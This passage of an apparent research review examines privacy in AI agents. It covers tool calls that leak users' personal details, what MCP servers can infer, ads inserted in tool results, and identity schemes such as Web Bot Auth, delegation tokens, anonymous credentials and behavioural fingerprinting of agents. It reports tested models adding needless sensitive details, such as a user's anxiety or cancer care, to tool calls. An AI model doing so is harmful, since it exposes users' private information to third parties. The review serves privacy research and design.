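Suppose a user asks an agent what the weather will be like near their oncologist's office at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer centre in New York. The weather service needs only the city and the date, but the agent may also send the centre's full name and address, which suggests that the user has cancer. *ToolMinimize* (Li and Xu, 2026) uses this example to explain why software that searches for names and ID numbers misses much of what agents disclose.

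Li and Xu gave 20 everyday requests containing personal information to three models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3. Between 81% and 88% of the resulting tool calls included a personal detail the tool did not need. When a user wanted to ask a manager for a day off, all three models mentioned the user's "severe anxiety and panic attacks since the layoffs". Explicit instructions to protect privacy reduced the share to 36% for GPT-4o and 50% for Claude, but only to 76% for Llama. Li and Xu chose requests with something to leak, so these percentages don't apply to tool calls in general, and the models are now old.

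Newer models still differ widely in how often they disclose information they shouldn't. *Capable but Careless* (2026) tested how 15 agents that operate a computer's programs handled ordinary personal-assistant requests. Twelve disclosed something inappropriate in more than half the scenarios. Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 13.7% and refused only 1.7% of requests, so refusals don't explain its lower rate. Agents can therefore be useful and discreet, but users would have difficulty telling which ones are.

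An agent with memory has more information it could disclose to the services it calls. A booking tool could receive facts from old conversations, as the recipients of Gemini's emails did in the audit by Jarin and colleagues.

### What a service can infer

*How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested what an observer could learn about a user from an agent's tool calls alone. The researchers invented 1,000 people, gave each 17 attributes such as religion, citizenship and phone number, and had an agent carry out four tasks for each person using real MCP tools. The tasks covered travel, health, shopping and career learning. A language model then guessed the attributes from the calls, without seeing the conversations.

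| What the guessing model saw | Share of attributes it guessed correctly |
|---|---|
| Only the list of attributes | 18.0% |
| Tool details and the order of calls, without arguments or results | 14.5% |
| Calls to one server | 24.2% |
| All calls in one task | 26.3% |
| All calls in four linked tasks | 32.8% |

Knowing which tools the agent had called did not help without the contents of the calls. The calls visible to a single server gave a modest advantage over guessing, and linking the four tasks more than doubled that advantage. Few services could see all four tasks, but an agent's maker could. So could a gateway that relays an agent's calls to many servers, if it could link those calls to the same person.

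The observer almost never recovered exact identifiers. Of 16,000 guesses at names, phone numbers, email addresses and government ID numbers, 35 were right, and 34 of those were names. This is partly because the researchers kept identifiers and unrelated sensitive facts out of the tasks. A real booking includes the customer's name, and users who mention more than a task requires would probably reveal more than these invented people did.

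### Advertisements in tool results

Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026), in *Ads for Agents*, searched for advertising on public MCP servers in November 2026. They contacted 332,130 addresses, of which 101,363 listed their tools without requiring a login, and then called tools that only look things up. They found evidence of advertising on 579 of the open servers, or 0.57%. The true number could be higher because they could not examine another 159,724 servers that required credentials, which let a server identify the caller.

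Ad-serving tools already chose advertisements based on what the agent sent. When the researchers repeated a query, they received almost the same advertisements. When they changed the topic, or kept it but made clear that the user wanted to buy something, the selection changed substantially on average, although the topic made no difference for 45% of the tools. The researchers used no accounts, so the servers did not need a user profile to do this, because the request itself showed what the person wanted, as with ChatGPT.

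Only 9.3% of the advertisements carried an explicit sponsored label, and about two thirds of the links hid their destination. The model processes the result before the customer sees it and may omit the label even when there is one, so the customer could mistake a restaurant's advertisement for the agent's own recommendation.

This study partly contradicts the prediction that second uses would appear first among companies whose tools serve many agents. The researchers identified 173 advertising networks aimed at AI agents, but found references to them in the descriptions of only 10 servers. Operators had inserted the advertisements themselves on about half of the 226 servers that returned any, mostly as links that earn a commission on sales. The researchers could not tell who had placed 42% of the advertisements, so networks may have a larger role than these figures suggest. Choosing a paid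 result for the current query is a mild second use. Keeping the query to build a profile would be more serious, but the researchers did not test whether any server did so.

### Minimal arguments and user approval

Li and Xu also built a program that sits between the agent and its tools and rewrites each call. It deletes optional details, replaces an address with a city, and gives a counselling appointment a neutral title. They scored each unnecessary detail by its sensitivity and by how much the user could trust the recipient. In 307 live calls, rewriting lowered the total score by 81% to 92%, and the arguments still worked. The score for the weather request above fell from 10 to 0.

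The program can remove only what it detects, and in its standard form it recognised about 70% of location details but only 43% of direct identifiers such as email addresses and phone numbers. Tool makers could reduce the need for this filtering by replacing free text with narrower inputs. For example, a restaurant could offer a list of foods to avoid, with no space for a diagnosis.

Asking the user to approve each call leaves the decision to the person who knows best what is private. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) reports that MCP apps ask for confirmation of every call by default and display the arguments, but also offer automatic modes for all tools or selected ones. These modes are appealing because a single task can involve many calls. In the study by Duan and colleagues, 4,000 tasks with invented users produced 67,950 calls, or about 17 per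 task. Someone who had to approve 17 messages to plan a trip would probably soon stop reading them. Approval is more likely to work if the client asks only when a call contains something sensitive, but the software must then be able to recognise sensitive information.

### Information-flow control and review

Information-flow control can keep a diagnosis from reaching the restaurant without anyone having to recognise it in a finished sentence. Software labels the colitis note when the note leaves memory, for example "health, medical services only". Anything the model derives from the note inherits the label. Before the client sends the notes to the restaurant, it compares the label with the rule and blocks the call or asks the user.

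*Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026), a survey of agent privacy, recommends this approach above the other advanced safeguards it reviews, and finds that it was the only one that addressed both harmless facts that become revealing in combination and inferences drawn across several sessions. However, the approach is overly cautious. Once the model has read the colitis note, a strict system must assume that everything the model writes next may depend on that note, including the time of the booking. The labels also stop working when the data reaches the restaurant's server. Some researchers have proposed conditions that travel with the data, but the recipient would have to honour them, and P3P and Do Not Track failed for lack of such cooperation.

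App directories could expel tools that misuse data, as Apple and Google did with X-Mode's kit, but the early record is poor. Wu and colleagues noted that OpenAI said it might not review custom GPTs, and cited a report that the company had removed some offending ones only after publicity. MCP also has no single app store. Pouryousef and colleagues identified 155 possible directories, so a server that one directory rejects can probably appear in another. The agent's maker has more control because its client makes every call, so it can refuse to contact a server even if a directory lists it.

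### Comparing tool calls with third-party cookies

As predicted, tool calls always meet the condition that others have access to the data. They meet the persistence condition when the user logs in, or when an operator keeps arguments that identify the user. Whether the user notices the collection depends on the client's settings, and in automatic modes the user probably won't. The advertising networks show that some companies expect to gain from it, though the market is still tiny. The agent's maker is the gatekeeper, and if it sells advertising itself, it may have little standing to expel others for doing so.

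Tool calls most resemble third-party cookies in what can happen after the data arrives. A restaurant's booking company can pass a customer's notes from its own server to an analytics or advertising firm, and neither the customer nor the agent would see it. The data exchanges that follow a cookie sync are hidden in the same way. The studies of MCP tools trace data only as far as the server that receives the call, so they can't show whether operators pass it on.

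The comparison does not hold for the call itself, because the user's task usually depends on it. A browser can block the cookie from an ad server the reader never asked for and still display the news article, but an agent that blocks the booking service cannot book the table the user wants. The advertising Action in Healthy Chef is the exception, since it played no part in the task and an agent could have refused to call it and still provided the recipe.

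An agent's model writes the arguments of each tool call, whereas a browser can only send a cookie or withhold it. The agent's maker can therefore reduce what a tool receives without the tool maker's agreement, and the agent can still complete a task such as a restaurant booking. Browser makers could similarly have limited third-party cookies by default in 1997, but did not. Agent makers would have to do more than change a default, because their models must also judge which details the restaurant needs.

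## Agent identity schemes: proving who an agent is without tracking its user

Some restaurants don't offer a tool that an agent can call, so the agent often opens the restaurant's website in a browser and fills in the form as a customer would. The website's owner has to decide whether to allow this, usually without knowing what the agent is or who sent it.

### What a website needs to know

Cloudflare, which delivers and protects traffic for a large share of the world's websites, reported in *Content Independence Day, one year on* (2026) that more than half of internet traffic now comes from software. Fortune (2026) reported that traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms had grown by 7,851% in a year. That figure comes from HUMAN Security, which sells bot detection. The growth probably started from a small base.

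Some automated visitors are abusive, such as programs that try stolen passwords or buy up tickets for resale. Others, such as AI crawlers, cost publishers money to serve but send back few readers, and a publisher can charge the crawlers' owners only if it knows who they are. Identification also matters for liability. A restaurant that receives a booking for 40 people instead of four wants evidence that a customer authorised it.

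An identity scheme might prove which software is visiting, which company runs that software, or which person it acts for. A site that wants to stop a flood of requests needs to know only the company, which it can block or bill. A site that lets an agent change Anna Keller's booking needs to know that the agent acts for her. Which software is visiting is the hardest to prove. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out that a simple script can use the same authenticated identity as an AI agent, so a site needs a separate test to show that a model is taking part.

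### How Web Bot Auth works

Anyone can copy another program's User-Agent header, and a list of approved IP addresses is hard to maintain. Web Bot Auth replaces both with a digital signature. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes the procedure.

1. The agent's operator creates a pair of keys. It keeps the secret key, which makes signatures, and publishes the other, which can only check them, at a fixed address on its own domain.
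2. When the agent requests a page, its software signs the name of the site it is visiting, the address of the published key, and the times between which the signature is valid. Meunier and Major recommend a limit of 24 hours.
3. The software adds the signature to the request.
4. The site's server fetches the published key, unless it already has a copy, and checks the signature.
5. The site's owner decides whether to admit, slow down or block requests from that operator.

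A signed request carries three extra headers, which look roughly like this:

```
Signature-Agent: sig="https://agent.example"
Signature-Input: sig=("@authority" "signature-agent";key="sig");
    created=1796428800; expires=1796432400;
    keyid="k7Qx"; tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig=:bWFkZSB1cA==:
```

A valid signature proves that somebody holding the operator's key signed the request, but not that the operator is honest or that any user authorised the visit. If the signature covers only the site's name, as the draft allows, anyone who obtains a copy can use it to request any page on that site until the signature expires.

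The IETF approved a working group on agent identity in October 2025. Its charter, on the IETF page *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*, excludes authenticating the agent's user and detecting bots that do not sign their requests. The group was due to send its main specification to the IESG for approval in April 2026, but the September draft was still with the group.

Companies have begun using the scheme anyway. AWS (2025), Amazon's cloud business, added it to its web firewall in November 2025 and lets verified agents through automatically. Akamai leaves the choice to each customer. Google signs only some of its agents' requests and advises sites to keep checking IP addresses, according to its *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)*. Of the 30 agents covered by *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests, and six presented themselves as ordinary Chrome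 browsers.

### Tokens that name the user

If Anna gave an agent her password to manage her bookings, it could do anything she can, and the booking company could not tell the two apart. Delegated authorisation avoids this. The company asks Anna to log in and approve the agent, then gives the agent a token that allows only certain actions for a limited time. Many websites already do this with a standard called OAuth, and MCP uses a recent version of it, according to *AI Identity* (2026).

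An ordinary OAuth token may not show whether an AI agent is using it or how far its authority extends. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), Tobin South and colleagues proposed combining three tokens. One identifies the user, one describes the agent, and a delegation token ties them together and sets the limits. In simplified form, Anna's delegation might read:

```
user:     Anna Keller's account with this booking company
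agent:    travel assistant run by Example AI
may do:   change bookings for December 2026
deposit:  no more than 80 euros
expires:  12 December 2026
```

The booking company learns little new, since Anna already has an account there. The proposal builds on OpenID Connect, a login standard that lets a login provider give each site a different number for the same user. This works like a partitioned cookie, unless the provider also sends Anna's email address.

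Other proposals would reveal the user's name to more sites. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) proposes that agents declare in HTTP headers who they are, what they intend and which human they represent. The paper compares this with the User-Agent header, but millions of people send the same User-Agent value. A header that named Anna would identify her even to a news site she reads without logging in, whereas a third-party cookie gave an ad company only a number.

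### Paying through an agent

A shop that accepts a payment from software risks a dispute if the cardholder later denies having ordered anything. Visa announced its Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025 to deal with this. The protocol builds on the same signatures as Web Bot Auth. An approved agent signs its request to show that Visa recognises it and that it is there to browse or buy. It can also send payment details and information that helps the shop recognise the customer, such as whether she has an account there.

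That information is useful at the checkout, where the shop would learn who the customer is anyway. Sending it while the agent is still comparing prices is a greater privacy concern. Someone who looks at ten shops without logging in usually gives her name only to the one she buys from, but an agent that identified her to every shop would give all ten a record of her interest. The agent's maker could prevent this by having the agent send her details only after she has chosen a shop.

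### How much a key reveals

A signature reveals less about a user when more people's agents sign with the same key. If eight operators have equal numbers of customers and each uses one key for all of them, the key narrows a visitor down to one-eighth of those customers, which is 3 bits by the formula used for fingerprints. The table gives the bits for smaller groups and the number of visitors who would share each key on a site with 100,000 agent users.

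| Who shares a key | Bits revealed | Visitors per key on the site |
|---|---|---|
| All customers of one of 8 operators | 3 | 12,500 |
| All customers of one of 1,000 operators | 10 | 100 |
| All customers of one of a million operators | 20 | Usually 1 |
| Nobody, with a billion users | 30 | 1 |

A key unique to one user singles out that person on every site that receives it, so the sites can compare their records without cookie syncing.

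The shared keys in the table protect people only while a few large operators dominate. A key used by 60% of visitors reveals 0.7 bits of identifying information and one used by 1% reveals 6.6, so customers of small operators are easier to identify. PPC Land reported that Cloudflare's engineers had proposed a registry format to help sites find the keys of the next 1,000 or 1,000,000 agents. Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* objects that the current system makes Cloudflare the arbiter of which agents count. An open network with many small signers would reduce Cloudflare's power, but each signature would identify its user more precisely. Someone who runs an agent from their own domain is its only user, so the operator's key in effect identifies them.

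Meunier and Major warn that a key tied to one person can be used to track that person, and advise against long-lived identifiers. Yet in one of their examples, Alice's agent has the key address agent.alice.example. Replacing the key regularly would not protect her, because the address stays the same so that sites can keep recognising the agent. The editors have also removed formal IETF requirement words, such as "should", from their guidance on personal keys. Even firm wording can be ignored, as RFC 2109's cookie rule was.

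Shared keys can still work well, especially when the agent runs on its operator's servers, which hide the customer's device from websites as well as tools. This protection ends if the agent logs in or fills in her details.

### Anonymous credentials

With a shared key, a site can't tell one customer from another. If one person uses an agent to flood the site with requests, the owner has to slow down or block everybody who uses that operator. Giving each customer an identifier would solve this problem but also allow tracking.

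An anonymous credential lets someone prove a property, such as being within a rate limit, without revealing who they are or linking one visit to the next. The simplest kind uses blind signatures, which the cryptographer David Chaum devised in the early 1980s. Suppose an issuer allows each customer 100 requests a day and gives out one token per request. The example below uses small numbers and arithmetic that wraps round at 33, as a clock wraps round at 12.

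1. Anna's software picks a random number, 17. It disguises it by choosing a secret factor, 2, and multiplying 17 by 2³. The result, 136, wraps round to 4.
2. The software sends 4 to the issuer, which checks that Anna has received fewer than 100 tokens today. The issuer signs by raising the number to a secret power, here the seventh, which gives 16 after wrapping round.
3. The software removes the disguise by dividing 16 by 2. It now has 8, a valid signature for 17.
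4. The agent gives the site both 17 and 8. The site checks them by raising 8 to a public power, here the third. The result is 512, which wraps round to 17.
5. The site records that somebody has spent 17 and refuses it next time.

The issuer saw only 4 and 16, and it cannot work backwards to 17 because almost any number could have produced 4 with a different secret factor. Even if the issuer and the site compared their records, they could not tell that this visit was Anna's. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long so nobody can work out the secret power.

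The IETF published a standard for such tokens, Privacy Pass, in 2024. In October 2025, Cloudflare proposed newer credentials for limiting agents. One of them lets an agent show a single credential a fixed number of times. Each time, the agent proves that it is still within its limit, and the site cannot link the showings to each other.

These schemes take more work to run than ordinary signatures. Sites have to remember spent tokens, at least until they expire. In some of the designs that need less computation, only the issuer can check a token, which suits a company like Cloudflare that both issues credentials and guards many sites, but not a small independent site. Somebody must also decide who gets a credential, and people without an accepted account or device may be shut out. A site can limit an abuser but cannot recognise the same person later, so anonymous credentials suit rate limits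 better than permanent bans. The credentials also do not hide other information the agent reveals, such as a delivery address.

### Recognising agents without their help

Agents that do not sign still leave traces. Two research teams tested in 2026 whether a website could use these to recognise them.

In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) built a website where visitors booked a flight, shopped and posted in a forum. Seven agents, including ChatGPT Agent, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet, each made 1,000 visits, and 56 students did the same tasks on their own computers. The site recorded browser details with the FingerprintJS script and logged typing, scrolling and mouse movements.

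The browser details often matched because some agents ran in the same browser on the same machine. Behaviour made it easier to tell agents from students. Some agents pasted text instead of typing it, one pressed keys a few milliseconds apart, and all of them clicked without first moving the mouse to the spot. Students typed more slowly and less evenly.

In *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026), Kang, Jeong and colleagues ran six agents 30 times each through seven pages and compared them with 30 people and three traditional web crawlers. They examined mouse and keyboard input, request timing, HTTP headers and how each visitor set up its encrypted connection. Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT had almost the same headers and connection setups, but the researchers could tell them apart by their mouse movements and key presses.

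The table gives each classifier's F1 score, which penalises both missed agents and false alarms and is 1 when there are no mistakes.

| Evidence used | Wang and colleagues | Kang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Browser details | 0.82 | Not tested separately |
| HTTP headers | Not tested | 0.79 |
| Behaviour | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Everything combined | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Behaviour, on a task the classifier had not seen | 0.63 to 0.80 | Not tested |
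| Everything, on a task the classifier had not seen | 0.93 to 0.97 | Not tested |

These scores overstate how well the method would work on a real site. Both teams used their own test sites, and Kang and colleagues' participants all used the same laptop, which belonged to the researchers. Neither team tested agents that were deliberately imitating people. Wang and colleagues held back a fifth of their data for testing, including only about 110 of the 546 human sessions. Even with a perfect score on those sessions, the true error rate could be almost 3%, which would mean mistaking nearly 3,000 people a day for machines on a site with 100,000 daily human visitors.

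Such systems also have to monitor people to find the agents. Kang and colleagues cite a study of 150,000 people whose browsing habits were highly distinctive and changed only slowly over months, so scripts that log every visitor's typing and mouse movements could also help to recognise human visitors. Browser details carry a similar risk when an agent runs on its user's own computer. Wang and colleagues found that the fingerprints of most such agents largely reflected the machine they ran on, so a site that records an agent's fingerprint may be recording its user's.

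### Does weak identification lead to more fingerprinting?

Wang and colleagues argue that sites still need fingerprinting because signing is voluntary. Four of the seven agents they tested did not take part in Web Bot Auth. With Cloudflare's free controls for blocking AI bots switched on, only Manus failed to complete the tasks, probably because it identifies itself. Blocking agents that identify themselves gives others a reason to stay anonymous. AWS automatically admits verified agents, which gives agents a reason to identify themselves.

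In *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) describe the result as an arms race in which sites block agents indiscriminately, agent makers find ways around the blocks, and some sites sue. They want sites to let people use an authenticated agent anywhere those people could go themselves. Sites should also explain how they treat agents, and restrict them only as much as needed to prevent a specific harm. In return, they want agents to state their purpose and whom they act for.

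Better identification could become a privacy problem if it names the user. If every site demanded proof of the person behind an agent, people would carry one identifier across the web, and signing would identify them more accurately than fingerprinting does. Sites might also keep fingerprinting, because a thief who tests stolen passwords will not sign honestly, and banks and shops would still need to detect unsigned bots. Better schemes can reduce the need to fingerprint honest agents, but they give sites little reason to stop fingerprinting everybody else.

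### Accountability and privacy

Alan Chan, who also worked on the delegation proposal, has argued for agent identifiers as a way to hold people responsible. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), by Chan and colleagues, points out that when an AI system causes harm, it may be unclear whom to investigate or whom to contact to shut it down. The paper proposes giving each instance of a system, such as one chat session, an identifier with information attached for those who interact with it. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), also by Chan and colleagues, considers identifiers together with activity logs and real-time monitoring, and acknowledges that these measures could threaten privacy and concentrate power.

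Privacy advocates worry about what happens when websites require proof of identity. In 2023 Google engineers proposed Web Environment Integrity, which would have let a website ask a trusted company to vouch for a visitor's browser and device. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and Mozilla opposed it, partly because sites could have shut out people whose software no approved company would certify. Google dropped the proposal that November. Required identifiers can also be used for tracking. Licence plates exist so that police can trace a car after an accident, but automatic cameras now use them to record where ordinary drivers go.

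The two sides disagree less than this suggests, because an investigator does not need every site to recognise every user. An agent could show each site a random number that changes every session, while its operator keeps a private record of which account each number belonged to. A restaurant with a complaint would send the number to the operator, which could warn or ban the customer. This would satisfy Chan's investigator without letting two restaurants use the numbers to tell that they had served the same customer.

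The restaurant has to trust the operator to act, and the scheme would not satisfy fraud companies that want to recognise an offender from one shop to the next, as Iovation did with devices. The police could also obtain the operator's records by bringing it a session number, just as they took TeleGuard's push token to Google. Deleting the records after a few weeks would limit this, but it would also limit how far back an investigator could look.

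### Identity schemes and the five conditions

| What the agent presents | What a site learns | Whether two sites can link one user's visits |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's shared key | Which company runs the agent | Only with other clues |
| Lasting key or address for each user | That this is the same user as before | Yes |
| Delegation token | The user's account with that site | If it includes an email address or other shared identifier |
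| Anonymous credential | That the user is within a limit | Only with other clues |
| No signature, but a fingerprint | The probable software, and sometimes the user's device | Often |

Persistence matters mainly when a key belongs to one person. All the signature schemes meet the condition that others have access, because strangers have to be able to read a signature. Companies that check signatures for many sites, such as Cloudflare, see more than any single site does. Bandara and colleagues put Cloudflare's share of global internet traffic at over 16%. Collection is also easy to miss, because the agent's software adds the headers and the user never sees them.

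When all of an operator's customers share one key, a website can't block one abusive user without blocking the rest. Site owners are therefore likely to press for a key per user, which advertisers could later exploit to track people. Anonymous credentials would remove most of the reason for per-user keys, but they are not yet in common use for agents.

The operator has the most control over whether an agent's key can be used to track its user, because it decides which key its agents present. The IETF group has left user authentication out of its work, but it can't stop an operator from giving each customer a separate key. ChatGPT Agent's signature identifies the product, not the customer. The earlier prediction that sites would use lasting personal keys to link visits remains untested because no scheme with one lasting key per user has become common.
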